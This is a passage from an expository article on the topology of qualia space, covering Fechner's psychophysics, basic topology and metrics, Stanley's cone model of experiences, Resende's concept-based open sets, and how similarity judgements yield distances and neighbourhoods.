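# The topology of qualia space and the claim that similar experiences lie close together

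## Experiences as points in a space

A qualia space is a mathematical space whose points are possible experiences, or possible qualities of experience. The way crimson looks to someone would be one point, and the way scarlet looks would be another. In some versions, everything a person sees, feels and thinks at one moment would be a single point. The idea draws on the philosophy of mind and on psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Most qualia spaces define distances between points, so that similar experiences lie close together. In 1999 the mathematician Richard P. Stanley proposed that all possible experiences form one space with a topology, a structure that determines what is continuous and what is connected but need not define distances.

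Experience was already being treated this way in 1860, when Gustav Theodor Fechner proposed in *Elements of Psychophysics* that the magnitude of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. His formula made a loudness or a felt weight a position on a line. Research on consciousness has mostly relied on words and yes-or-no classifications, such as whether the subject saw the stimulus. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, points out that a report of seeing red conveys little, since it omits the shade and everything else the subject was experiencing, and suggests that a map of possible experiences could help in the way a map helps a walker who has only a few bearings. Such maps now appear in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience under names such as "quality spaces", "experience spaces" and "phenomenal spaces". Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues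 (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, hope that the relations among experiences will narrow the search for the physical processes behind them. On this view, if red is more like orange than like blue, the neural activity behind the three should show the same pattern.

### Qualia and total experiences

A quale (plural "qualia") is a felt quality of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives examples such as running one's fingers over sandpaper, smelling a skunk and becoming extremely angry. There is something it is like to undergo each of these. In this broad sense, perceptions, bodily sensations, emotions and moods all have qualia, and philosophers dispute whether thoughts have any of their own. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, describes qualia as "the ways things seem to us" and gives the example of how a glass of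 milk looks at sunset.

Charles Sanders Peirce used the word "quale" loosely in 1866, applying it to every combination of sensations and even to his "whole personal consciousness". Crane (2000), in *The origins of qualia*, traces the technical use to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis and his 1929 book *Mind and the World Order*. Lewis held that in any experience something is given before the mind interprets it, and that qualia are the recognisable qualities of this given, such as the immediacy of redness or loudness. They can recur from one experience to the next. They are not properties of external objects, because the same objective blueness can produce many colour qualia in different situations. Lewis thought that ordinary language has no names for qualia, so we can only "locate" a quale by stating when it recurs and how it relates to other things, which does not describe the quale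 itself.

Later philosophers used "qualia" for properties of the experience itself rather than of what is experienced, and the word has been ambiguous ever since. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, distinguishes the two senses using the example of an apple. The red that the apple appears to have is a property of how the apple looks. It differs from the property of the apple-picker's inner state that makes the apple look red, and a sensation of red need not itself be red. Either kind of property can be arranged by similarity, so either can supply the points of a space. Some writers also define qualia as ineffable, private and non-physical. Dennett denies that anything fits that definition, but someone can agree with him and still accept qualia in the broad sense, which is all that the idea of a qualia space requires.

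A total experience is everything a subject experiences at one moment, taken as a whole. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) describe someone who sees a red book and a green tree, hears birds, feels faintly hungry, has a pain in the shoulder, is somewhat melancholy and is thinking about the nature of reality. If these experiences are unified, there is a "total conscious state" that includes them all and is itself a conscious state, in addition to the individual experiences. Bayne and Chalmers find this plausible but are not certain of it. Rudolf Carnap had earlier used total experiences as the elements of his system to avoid a commitment to atoms of experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness*.

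A space of total experiences does not follow directly from the spaces of separate qualities, such as colours, sounds and aches, because these qualities affect one another. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues cite the influence of a colour's saturation on an object's apparent size, and the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the syllable a listener hears. They call the quality of a single aspect of experience, such as a colour, a "narrow" quale and the quality of the whole experience a "broad" quale, and they doubt that the broad quale is merely an aggregate of the narrow ones.

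### Four spaces that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject use "space" for at least four things, and what is true of one may not be true of another.

A quality space orders the qualities of one sense. In Clark's definition, relative distance in this ordering represents relative similarity, so orange lies between red and yellow. Three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness) are enough for coloured lights under laboratory conditions. The number depends on the sample, though. Brown appears only with a bright surround, so a space built from isolated lights omits it, and gloss, mist and translucency each require further dimensions.

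Each point in a space of total experiences is a whole moment of consciousness. If the pain in a subject's shoulder is replaced by an itch, the subject moves to a different point in this space, even though their colour experiences keep the same positions in the quality space for colour.

Physics describes the space of stimuli, in which light of 600 nanometres lies between light of 580 and light of 620. Clark gives two reasons not to read the order of the colours off that scale. First, different mixtures of wavelengths, known as metamers, can look exactly alike, so stimuli that are far apart by any physical measure may present the same quality. Second, one stimulus can present different qualities. After a flood of red light, for example, a light that looked neutral before will look greenish. A full statement that two colours match has to name the two stimuli, the observer, the observer's state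 of adaptation, the illumination, the surround, the viewing angle and the apparent size, because the match may fail if any of these changes.

Finally, there is the space that people seem to see and hear around them, in which a siren sounds far off and a book lies to the left of a cup. Its points are apparent places. A red dot and a green dot that almost touch on a screen are close together in this space, but their colours are far apart in the quality space. Clark imagines two bird cheeps that sound exactly the same, one overhead and one off to the left. The listener can tell them apart only by where they seem to be, and does not count this as a difference in how they sound. Places also differ from qualities because red can appear in several spots at once, while each spot occurs only once in the visual field. However, moving a red spot from left to right does change the total experience. The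 space of apparent places is part of what a single experience contains, whereas a qualia space relates different experiences to each other, including ones such as melancholy that may not present anything as having a location.

### Open sets and neighbourhoods

Everyday nearness comes with a number, so many metres or minutes. Topology does without the number. It starts from a set of points and a choice of which subsets count as *open*, and the choice has to obey three rules:

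- the empty set and the whole set are open;
- the union of any number of open sets is open;
- the intersection of any two open sets is open.

On a straight road, under the usual choice of open sets, a stretch is open if it leaves out its end markers. A walker anywhere in such a stretch can go at least a small distance either way without leaving it. A stretch that includes an end marker is not open, because any step past the marker leaves the stretch. The third rule extends to any finite number of open sets, but not to infinitely many. Open stretches of a metre, half a metre, a third of a metre and so on, all centred on one milestone, have only the milestone's position in common, and a single position is not open.

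A *neighbourhood* of a point is a set that contains an open set around that point. It need not be small, so the whole road is a neighbourhood of every spot on it. The entire family of a point's neighbourhoods matters, and on a road that family includes ever smaller stretches around the point.

Lee-Youngzie and colleagues give the visual field a coarse topology with five open sets: the empty set, the left half of the field, the right half, the region around the vertical midline where the halves overlap, and the whole field. These sets satisfy the rules for a topology because the two halves intersect in the midline region and together make up the field. But two spots far to the left belong to exactly the same open sets, so this topology doesn't distinguish them.

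Open sets can be used to define *continuity*. A function from one space to another is continuous at a point p if every neighbourhood of its value at p, however small, contains the values of all the points in some neighbourhood of p. For example, a dimmer makes a lamp's brightness a continuous function of the knob's position. For any band around the present brightness, some small range of knob positions around the present one keeps the brightness within that band. If the knob instead clicks from dim to bright, the function is discontinuous at the click. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) point out in *The Fechnerian Idea* that Fechner assumed the magnitude of a sensation to be a continuous function of the stimulus.

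A space is *connected* if it is not the union of two non-empty open sets with no point in common. An unbroken road is connected. If a flood washes away a section in the middle, the road is no longer connected, because the two remaining parts are each open in what is left.

A *homeomorphism* is a one-to-one correspondence between two spaces that is continuous in both directions. Spaces related by a homeomorphism share every topological property, as a rubber band does with the same band stretched. A one-to-one correspondence can be continuous in one direction but not the other. For example, each moment of a day, from midnight up to but not including the next midnight, corresponds to a position on a 24-hour dial. This one-to-one correspondence is continuous from day to dial, but discontinuous at midnight in the other direction, because 23:59 and 00:01 are close together on the dial and almost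 a whole day apart on the time line.

### How distances produce a topology

A *metric* is a function d that assigns a distance to every pair of points. The distance is never negative, and it is zero only between a point and itself. It is also symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). Finally, it satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

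The *ball* of radius r around x is the set of all points whose distance from x is less than r. A metric defines a topology in which a set is open exactly when each of its points has some ball around it that lies wholly inside the set. The triangle inequality ensures that balls are themselves open. If y lies in the ball of radius r around x, then s = r − d(x, y) is positive. Any z in the ball of radius s around y satisfies d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) < r, so this ball lies inside the larger one.

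Quite different metrics can yield the same topology. In Fechner's theory, as Dzhafarov and Colonius reconstruct it, the felt dissimilarity of two stimuli a and b, with b the stronger, is D(a, b) = K log(b/a), where K is a positive constant. If K is 1 and the logarithms are base ten, D equals the increase in the logarithm, which Fechner calculated as 0.3010 when a stimulus of 10 rises by 10 units, but only 0.0043 when a stimulus of 1000 does. The two steps are equal when measured by subtraction, but under D the first is about seventy times as large as the second. Even so, every ball in either metric contains a ball in the other with the same centre, so both metrics generate the same open sets, and Fechner's law cannot be recovered from the topology alone.

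Distances under D also add up, which is not true of every metric. If b lies between a and c in strength, then D(a, c) = D(a, b) + D(b, c), whereas the triangle inequality guarantees only that D(a, c) is at most that sum. The stimuli therefore lie along a line. The hours on a twelve-hour clock face do not, if distance is measured the shorter way round, because 12 to 4, 4 to 8 and 12 to 8 are all four hours apart.

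### The line and the circle

That difference between a line and a circle depends on distances. Another difference remains under any change of distances that keeps the same open sets. Removing one point from a line, anywhere except at an end, splits the rest into two pieces. Splitting a circle requires removing two points, because after one is removed, any two of the remaining points can still be joined by going around the circle in the direction that avoids the gap.

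No homeomorphism exists between a line and a circle, so stretching, squeezing or relabelling cannot turn one into the other. Suppose there were a homeomorphism, and it paired an interior point p of the line with a point q of the circle. If both points were deleted, it would still match the remaining points continuously in both directions. But the line would then be in two pieces and the circle in one, which is impossible because homeomorphisms preserve connectedness.

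Nobody can remove an experience from the range of possible ones to test whether the rest stay connected, but a line and a ring also differ in how an experience can change. If loudnesses form a line, as in Fechner's account, a tone that swells smoothly from faint to deafening has to pass through every loudness in between. Experimenters working from similarity judgements place hues on a ring, which allows two routes from red to green, one through yellow and one through blue, so the change can avoid any given hue in between.

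## Stanley's qualia space

Richard Stanley is a combinatorialist, a mathematician who counts and arranges finite structures. He worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1973 until he retired in 2018, according to MacTutor's *Richard Peter Stanley*. His article "Qualia Space" appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 1999. *Publications of Richard P. Stanley* (Stanley, 2016) has 190 numbered items, including two early papers about topologies on finite sets, but omits "Qualia Space".

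Resende (2022), in *Qualia as physical measurements*, summarizes Stanley's proposal in one sentence, which says that spaces of qualia are "closed pointed cones in infinite dimensional separable real topological vector spaces". Resende, writing later and proposing a different model, does not give Stanley's reasons, so the explanations below of what each term would mean for experience come from the mathematics and not from Stanley's own arguments. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, also describe Stanley's structure as a topology on a set of qualia, but they object that any set can be given some topology. Resende does not mention distances, so anything the summary implies about closeness must come from the topology of the vector space.

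### The terms of the definition

A *real vector space* is a collection of things that one can add together and multiply by real numbers under the usual rules of arithmetic. For example, a pattern of brightness across a visual field can be a vector that assigns each place a number for how bright it looks, with 0 for complete darkness. Adding two patterns means adding their numbers place by place, and multiplying a pattern by 2 doubles the brightness everywhere. A *topological* vector space also has a topology in which both operations are continuous, so slight changes to the vectors or the multiplier change the result only slightly.

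Some vectors in this space cannot be experiences because they have negative brightness somewhere. The experiences form a *cone*, meaning that if x is an experience, so is t·x for every number t ≥ 0. *Topological classification of closed convex sets in Frechet spaces* (2010) uses this condition. In the example, the cone consists of the patterns with no negative numbers.

The natural reading of t is intensity, so t·x with t below 1 is a fainter version of x. A light can be half as bright and an ache half as painful, but it is not obvious what it would mean for thinking to be half as intense. This makes the reading harder to apply to a total experience that includes thinking, as Bayne and Chalmers's example does. If thoughts have qualia, a defender of the cone must either find an intensity for them or leave them out of the space.

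The cone also has no upper limit on intensity, so for every pain in it there is another a thousand times as strong. Human nervous systems presumably could not produce arbitrarily strong pains, so the cone can only describe what is possible for some conceivable subject. Even then, the lack of a limit is an assumption.

t doesn't measure the stimulus either. Suppose Fechner's logarithmic law holds and a light is ten times as strong as the faintest visible one. Doubling the sensation then takes a light a hundred times as strong as the faintest, because log 100 = 2 log 10. The topology determines neither Fechner's law nor what counts as double the sensation.

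At t = 0 every experience becomes the same point, the *origin*. In the brightness example the origin is complete darkness, and seeing darkness is still an experience. In a cone of total experiences, sights, sounds, pains and moods all go to zero together, so the origin would have to resemble deep anaesthesia, under which there is presumably no experience. Counting the absence of experience as a possible experience is odd, though perhaps no odder than counting zero as a quantity.

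A set is *closed* if it contains every point whose neighbourhoods all contain members of the set. So if a sequence of experiences converges to some vector, that vector is a possible experience too.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the surrounding vector space may lack the limit. *On dentability and cones with a large dual* (2024) considers the continuous functions on an infinite line that are zero outside some bounded stretch, with a function's length defined as its greatest absolute value. The non-negative functions can be read as patterns of light. Suppose a glow has brightness 1 at its centre and fades exponentially in both directions without ever reaching zero. Subtracting 1/n from it everywhere, and replacing any negative values with 0, gives a trimmed glow that is zero outside a bounded stretch. As n grows, the trimmed glows differ from one another by less and less, but they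 could only converge to the full glow, which isn't in the space. Yet the cone of non-negative patterns is closed and meets every other condition in Resende's sentence. The conditions therefore do not guarantee that experiences which grow ever more alike have a limit.

The same gap appears in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019), where similarity between qualia comes from an inner product, an operation that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. Qualia in that space may become ever more similar without converging to any quale. The paper's main solution is to add the missing limits, and its alternative is to assume that there are only finitely many classes of non-similar qualia. Adding limits is routine in mathematics, but each added point is supposed to be an experience, and the only reason to think that experience exists is that it makes the mathematics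 easier.

A space is *separable* if some of its points can be put in a numbered list such that every non-empty open set contains a point from the list. The real line is separable because the fractions can be listed this way. If the space is separable and its topology comes from a metric, the cone is separable too, so a single infinite list of experiences includes some arbitrarily close to any possible experience.

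"Pointed" has two meanings in mathematics. Some authors mean only that the cone contains the origin. Others mean that it contains no whole line through the origin, so x and −x both belong to it only when x is the origin. Resende does not specify which meaning Stanley intended. A closed cone always contains the origin, because x, x/2, x/3 and so on all belong to it and converge to the origin. The second meaning is a real restriction, because it implies that no experience is the negative of another. Brightness satisfies this condition, but pleasure and pain may not. If pain is negative pleasure, on one scale that passes through indifference, then the scale is a line and the cone is not pointed in this sense. To keep the condition, a theorist has to give pleasure and pain separate directions and then say what it is like to feel a good deal of both at once.

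Resende's sentence also leaves open whether the cone is *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. *Topological classification of closed convex sets in Frechet spaces* treats convexity as an extra condition on a cone, while *Closures of quadratic modules* (2009) counts every cone as convex. In a convex cone, the sum of two experiences is always another experience, which is unremarkable for patterns of brightness. The sum of a toothache and the smell of coffee would most obviously be having both at once, but Lee-Youngzie and colleagues pointed out that qualities that occur together can alter one another, and simple addition doesn't account for that.

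### Neighbourhoods and fading

Because addition is continuous, shifting the whole vector space by a fixed vector x is a homeomorphism, with the shift by −x as its inverse. The shift by x maps the neighbourhoods of the origin onto the neighbourhoods of x. Every neighbourhood of x therefore has the form x + U, where U is a neighbourhood of the origin, and y lies in it exactly when y − x lies in U.

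In a topological vector space, settling what counts as close to the origin also settles what counts as close to every other point. A topology alone does not link points in this way. In the five-set topology that Lee-Youngzie and colleagues put on the visual field, the smallest open set around a spot on the midline is the midline region, while the smallest one around a spot far to the left is the entire left half. Knowing the neighbourhoods of one spot does not help in working out those of the other.

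That is a strong assumption about experience. Suppose a faint hum starts in a silent room, and an identical hum starts beside a motorway. If both hums add the same vector, the change is small in both cases or in neither, whatever U we choose. Yet a listener would notice the hum in the silent room and probably miss it beside the motorway. A defender can reply that the hum beside the motorway adds nothing to the listener's experience, so there is no vector to add. But then adding sounds in the world does not correspond to adding vectors in qualia space, and the defender must explain what vector addition represents instead.

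Neighbourhoods in the cone are less uniform, because a shift can move experiences out of it. Loudness alone gives a ray that starts at silence. A tone partway along the ray can become slightly louder or softer, but silence can only become louder.

In a cone with infinitely many dimensions, every point can lie on the boundary. *Topological cones and positively polarizable hyperbolic norms* (2025) gives the example of infinite sequences of non-negative numbers with a finite sum, where the distance between two sequences is the sum of the differences between their entries. Each entry can be read as the degree to which some quality is present in an experience. Since the sum is finite, the degrees must shrink towards zero, so for any small amount ε, some quality is present to a degree less than ε. Lowering that quality by 2ε makes its degree negative, so the result is not an experience, even though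 it is only 2ε away from one. Every point of this cone therefore has non-experiences arbitrarily close to it. This need not happen with a finite list of qualities, because an experience that has some of every quality can change slightly in any direction and still be an experience.

Vectors outside the cone can be treated as differences between experiences. *Topological cones and positively polarizable hyperbolic norms* builds the surrounding space in this way, from pairs of members of the cone. Even if the cone's topology is fixed, the differences have more than one natural topology. The two that the paper compares agree only if the one that comes directly from the pairs makes addition and scaling continuous. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee that.

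Scaling is also continuous. As t falls from 1 to 0, t·x moves continuously from x to the origin, so every experience can fade gradually to nothing. Any two experiences are therefore joined by a path along which the first fades out and then the second fades in, so the cone is connected.

No experience is isolated, either. If x is not the origin, the slightly fainter experiences (1 − 1/n)·x converge to x, and x/n converges to the origin. A cone with more than one point therefore cannot have the discrete topology, in which every single point is an open set. This holds even without the usual assumption that a vector topology is *Hausdorff*, meaning that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Such a cone is also infinite, because each non-zero experience comes in infinitely many intensities. By contrast, the Qualia Research Institute, a group that aims to describe every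 conscious state mathematically, takes the number of such states to be unimaginably vast but finite, according to Closer to Truth, a website about science and philosophy.

All experiences can also fade at once, which shrinks the whole cone continuously to the origin. The cone therefore has no holes that could stop a loop from shrinking to a point. It can still contain a ring of hues, because the ring is only part of the space and contracts to the origin when all the hues fade together.

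All these paths run through the origin, which represents the absence of experience. A critic who denies that this absence is itself an experience will want to remove the origin. The remaining space is still connected if the cone is convex and contains no whole line, because x and y can then be mixed directly, with x at strength 1 − t and y at strength t. The mixture reaches the origin only if one experience is a negative multiple of the other, which the no-line condition excludes. If the cone is not convex, it might consist of just two rays, such as the loudnesses of one tone and the brightnesses of one light, which meet only at the origin. Removing the origin would then split the cone in two. So the claim that all experience forms one connected space depends on either counting the absence of experience as a point or being able to mix experiences.

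### A bright spot in a dark field

The definition leaves a good deal open about which experiences are close. Take a visual field of area 1 that is completely dark except for one spot of brightness 1, which covers 0.0001 of the field. The distance between this experience and complete darkness depends on the *norm*, the rule that gives each vector a length. Two standard norms for a pattern f are

- the L2 norm, √(∫ f²), which squares the brightness at each place, adds up over the field and takes the square root;
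- the maximum norm, max |f|, which is the greatest brightness anywhere.

The spot is at distance √(1² × 0.0001) = 0.01 from darkness in the L2 norm and at distance 1 in the maximum norm. A faint glow of brightness 0.01 over the entire field is at distance 0.01 from darkness in both norms. The spot and the glow are therefore equally close to darkness under the L2 norm, while the spot is a hundred times as far away under the maximum norm. Both results have some intuitive support. A single star in a black sky is conspicuous, which favors the maximum norm, but almost all of the sky still looks exactly as it did, which favors the L2 norm.

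The L2 norm and the maximum norm yield different open sets as well as different distances, which is not true of every pair of metrics. If the spot shrinks towards zero area while its brightness stays at 1, the experiences converge to darkness under the L2 norm but stay at distance 1 from it under the maximum norm. They can converge under the L2 norm even if the spot grows brighter without limit as it shrinks. For example, if the nth spot has brightness n and area 1/n⁴, its L2 distance from darkness is n × 1/n² = 1/n, which tends to zero.

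The choice of norm also affects which changes are continuous. If a spot of full brightness grows from a single point in a dark field, the experience moves away from darkness continuously in the L2 norm but jumps at the start in the maximum norm.

Both norms satisfy every condition in Resende's sentence, at least if the spots have slightly blurred edges, so that brightness varies continuously across the field. The blur can be narrow enough to leave the figures above almost unchanged. The continuous patterns then form an infinite-dimensional vector space that is separable under either norm, and the non-negative patterns form a closed cone that contains the origin and no whole line. The two resulting spaces have the same experiences, addition and scaling, and differ only in their topology.

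If the space includes patterns with perfectly sharp edges, however, separability excludes the maximum norm. Take the patterns that are fully bright to the left of some vertical boundary and dark to the right of it. Under the maximum norm, any two with different boundaries are at distance 1, however close the boundaries are, so balls of radius 1/2 around these patterns do not overlap. There are too many such balls for even an infinite list to have a member in each. This problem does not arise under the L2 norm, where the distance between two of these patterns is the square root of the area between their boundaries, which can be arbitrarily small. Knowing that experiences can have perfectly sharp edges would therefore rule out one candidate, but many others would remain.

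Some of the remaining topologies do not come from a norm. For the patterns of light on an infinite line, *On dentability and cones with a large dual* compares the maximum norm with the *weak topology*, in which patterns of limited brightness converge when the brightness at each place converges. If a spot of fixed size and brightness drifts along the line forever, every place eventually becomes dark and stays dark, so the experience converges to darkness in the weak topology. Under the L2 norm and the maximum norm, its distance from darkness never changes.

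### Whether experience has infinitely many dimensions

The ambiguity disappears in finite dimensions. Suppose the visual field is divided into N equal cells, each with a single brightness. The L2 norm of a pattern is never greater than its maximum norm, and the maximum norm is never greater than √N times the L2 norm. The two norms therefore give the same open sets, for the same reason as the two metrics on Fechner's stimuli. With 10,000 cells, the factor √N is 100, and a pattern with one lit cell reaches this limit because its L2 norm is 0.01 and its maximum norm is 1. As the cells become finer, the factor grows without limit, and for a continuous field no factor is large enough. More generally, all Hausdorff vector topologies on a finite-dimensional space have the same open sets.

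Much therefore depends on whether the space of experiences has infinitely many dimensions. Clark's quality space for isolated coloured lights has three, so the colour of a single light gives no reason to think there are infinitely many. The case for infinitely many dimensions comes from the arrangement of qualities across the visual field. If brightness can vary independently at every place in the field, no finite set of numbers is enough to specify every pattern.

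One objection is that a retina has finitely many receptors, so it would be surprising if a person's visual experience contained unlimited detail. The natural reply is that qualia space includes the experiences of all possible subjects. For any creature there could be another with sharper sight or an additional sense, and if this has no limit, no finite number of dimensions is enough for all their experiences. This reply depends on a generous view of which creatures are possible. Even if it is right, each subject's own experiences may fit into finitely many dimensions.

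That concession makes the choice of topology matter less than the bright spot suggested, because all the Hausdorff candidates agree within any finite-dimensional part of the space. They differ over sequences that involve more and more dimensions, such as the experiences of a series of ever sharper-sighted creatures. *Closures of quadratic modules* describes an extreme case, in which every finite-dimensional subspace has its ordinary topology but a sequence can converge only if it lies entirely within one such subspace. Suppose there are infinitely many independent qualities, and consider an experience of the first at full strength, then one of the second at half strength, one of the third at a third, and so on. These experiences become fainter without approaching the origin in this topology, because each introduces a new dimension.

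With 10,000 cells the space is finite-dimensional, so the same sequences converge to darkness under both norms, but the distance from darkness to one lit cell still differs by a factor of 100. The topology alone therefore does not determine whether the lit cell looks much like darkness.

Others doubt that a vector space is the right kind of structure. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Qualia Space*, Posina and Roy cite Stanley for the practice of reducing the qualities of experience to numbers and treating experiences as points in a vector space. For example, a red square is represented by the pair (red, square) in a two-dimensional space of colours and shapes. They object that colours and shapes have much more structure than points do, and that the two differ in kind of structure, since they class colour as an "intensive" quality and shape as an "extensive" one.

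The objection works better against the two-dimensional illustration than against an infinite-dimensional cone. A pattern of brightness is one point in the cone's vector space, and it still contains the shape of everything bright in the field. But Posina and Roy are right that the vector space does not mark which differences between points are of shape and which are of colour. Their alternative uses category theory, which studies structures through the maps between them. They define an extensive quality as a map that preserves the number of connected pieces, and an intensive quality as one that preserves the number of points. They leave the full description of composite qualities, such as coloured shapes, to later work.

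### Open sets as concepts

Resende also starts from a space of qualia, but obtains its open sets from concepts instead of from addition and scaling. He identifies a concept with the set of all qualia that fall under it. For example, a person called Alice has a concept of red that contains her experiences of a sunset and of someone's blushing face. Resende assumes that a brain or other physical device records each concept using finite resources, in response to finitely many occurrences of qualia. As a result, Alice can confirm that an experience is red when it clearly is, but in a borderline case she may never confirm that it is not.

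He compares this with a mark on a ruler. If the mark lies strictly between 1 and 2, a close enough look will establish that, but if it lies exactly at 2, no finite number of closer looks will rule out that it is slightly below. Open sets behave in the same way, which gives the rules for a topology a natural meaning. Alice can verify "red and bright" by verifying "red" and then "bright", so the intersection of two concepts is a concept. She can verify that at least one of infinitely many concepts applies by verifying just one of them, so any union of concepts is a concept. Verifying infinitely many concepts together could take forever, which fits the fact that an infinite intersection of open sets need not be open.

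For the bright spot, this approach replaces the choice of a norm with the question of what a subject can verify. Suppose a subject can verify by finite means that nothing in the field is brighter than one half. The experiences for which this holds then form an open set that contains darkness but none of the spots of brightness 1, so the shrinking spots do not converge to darkness. If the subject can verify only the average brightness of patches, there is no such open set, and the spots do converge to darkness.

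The drawback is that an open set no longer has to be a collection of similar experiences. The sunset and the blushing face both fall under Alice's concept of red but are otherwise not much alike. Resende adds the condition that two qualia falling under exactly the same concepts are the same quale. So for any two different qualia, some concept applies to one and not the other, but similar qualia need not share more concepts than dissimilar ones.

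## From similarity to distance to neighbourhood

Neither Stanley's conditions nor Resende's concepts guarantee that similar experiences lie close together. That is an additional claim, and it can mean at least three things.

### Convention, order and continuity

The claim that similar experiences lie close together can be a convention for drawing maps. Someone who makes a chart of colours decides to put similar ones near each other, much as a mapmaker decides to put north at the top. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, describe the usual procedure, in which people report which of two colours is more like a target colour and an algorithm converts their answers into distances. Closeness on the chart stands for similarity because its maker chose that meaning, so no fact about colours could make the convention false.

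The *order claim* is the factual claim that some chart can get all the comparisons right. It requires a metric d for which d(a, b) < d(c, e) exactly when a is more like b than c is like e. The claim would be false if a were more like b than b is like a, because a metric gives the same distance in both directions. It would also be false if comparisons were circular. Suppose a target is more like A than like B, more like B than like C, and more like C than like A. The distance from the target to A would then have to be smaller than itself. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found that people reliably make such circular judgements. The order claim is stronger, and easier to refute, if the chart may have only a few dimensions.

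The *continuity claim* is that experience varies continuously with something else, such as time, the light entering the eye or the state of the brain. It would be false if, for example, an arbitrarily small change in the light could replace one experience with a quite different one. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other, shows that the drawing alone does not determine the experience, since the experience flips while the drawing stays the same. It is weaker evidence that experience changes discontinuously over time, because a very fast transition through intermediate experiences might seem the same to the viewer as a sudden jump.

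The continuity claim presupposes a topology on experiences. If the only open sets are the empty set and the whole space, every function into the space is continuous and the claim is trivially true. If every set is open, an experience can never change continuously over time. A theorist who picks open sets because they make experience continuous has only adopted another convention. The open sets therefore need an independent source, and similarity is the obvious candidate.

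### From comparisons to distances

If someone has compared all the pairs among a finite number of experiences, and the comparisons are symmetric and free of circles, some metric always fits them. To construct one, we can list the pairs from most to least alike, give them increasing distances between 1 and 2, and put every experience at distance 0 from itself. Any detour through a third experience is then at least 1 + 1 = 2 long, and no direct distance is greater than 2, so the triangle inequality holds. The psychologist Amos Tversky made the underlying point in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that the triangle inequality, unlike symmetry, cannot be formulated in ordinal terms.

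A metric therefore contains information that the comparisons did not supply. If three pairs are ordered from most to least alike, distances of 1, 1.1 and 2 fit that order as well as 1, 1.9 and 2. To choose between them, researchers usually assume that differences add up, so that in a series of greys the difference between the two ends is the sum of the steps between them. Judgements about which of two steps is larger can then produce an interval scale, on which only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* examines methods that aim to produce such scales. But a method that assumes additivity cannot test it, as Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*.

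Order alone can still exclude some shapes. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025) use the rank order of similarity judgements to test whether a tree-like or one-dimensional arrangement could have produced them. For example, suppose that red, yellow, green and blue lie in that order around the colour ring, and that both opposite pairs (red and green, yellow and blue) are less alike than any neighbouring pair. If the four colours lay on a straight line, the two at the ends would be the farthest apart, so they would have to be an opposite pair, say red and green. In the order red, yellow, blue, green, yellow would be nearer to blue than to green, which contradicts the supposition because yellow and green are neighbours on the ring. The other possible orders fail in the same way.

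These comparisons rule out a straight line, but not a line bent into a horseshoe. If four colours are spaced evenly around a ring, cutting a gap in the ring between two of them leaves all the distances between the colours unchanged. The cut ring is homeomorphic to a straight line segment, so the four colours cannot show whether hues form a closed ring.

### From distances to open sets

Every experiment compares finitely many experiences, and any metric on finitely many points makes each single point an open set, because a ball with a radius smaller than the distance to the nearest other point contains only the point at its centre. The participants' judgements alone therefore give the same uninformative topology, whatever their answers. To get an unbroken line or ring, a theorist has to assume further experiences between those in the sample.

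Even infinitely many comparisons leave a choice. On the number line, compare the ordinary distance |x − y| with

d*(x, y) = 1 + |x − y| / (1 + |x − y|) if x and y differ, and 0 if they are the same.

The two metrics put all pairs of points in the same order. Every d* distance between different points lies between 1 and 2, so the triangle inequality still holds. But under d* the ball of radius 1 around any point contains only that point, so every point on the line is isolated. To recover the usual topology, a theorist must also assume that distances shrink to zero as experiences become more alike, or define the open sets directly from the comparisons.

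In the other direction, a topology does not determine which of two experiences is more similar to a third. The points 0, 1 and 1.9 on a line might stand for three loudnesses. Here 1.9 is nearer to 1 than 0 is, because the distances are 0.9 and 1. Cubing every number gives 0, 1 and 6.859, and now 0 is nearer to 1, because the distances are 1 and 5.859. Cubing is a homeomorphism of the line, with the cube root as its inverse, so it preserves the topology even though it changes which of the outer loudnesses is more like the middle one.

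A topology does determine convergence. The sequence 1.1, 1.01, 1.001, ... approaches 1 both before and after cubing. In any metric with the usual open sets, its points eventually come nearer to 1 than 0 is, although how soon depends on the metric. So the topology supports claims about what happens as experiences become more and more alike, but it does not determine which of two experiences is more like a third when all three are clearly different.

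Stanley's cone has addition and scaling as well as a topology, and these rule out cubing, because the cube of a sum is not the sum of the cubes. *Categorical colour geometry* explains, for colours, that in a vector space one can compare the sizes of parallel differences but not of arbitrary ones. In Stanley's cone, one can therefore tell whether a tone is nearer to silence or to a louder version of itself, but not whether making the tone louder is a bigger change than adding the smell of coffee.

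### Similarity with a direction

A metric gives the same distance in both directions, but Tversky doubted that similarity is symmetric. People say that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom the reverse. He gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries and asked which country in each pair they would rather describe as similar to the other. For one pair, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in the opposite order for the second group. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round (t(20) = 2.92, p < .01). Two groups of 67 showed the same asymmetry with 16 pairs of geometric figures.

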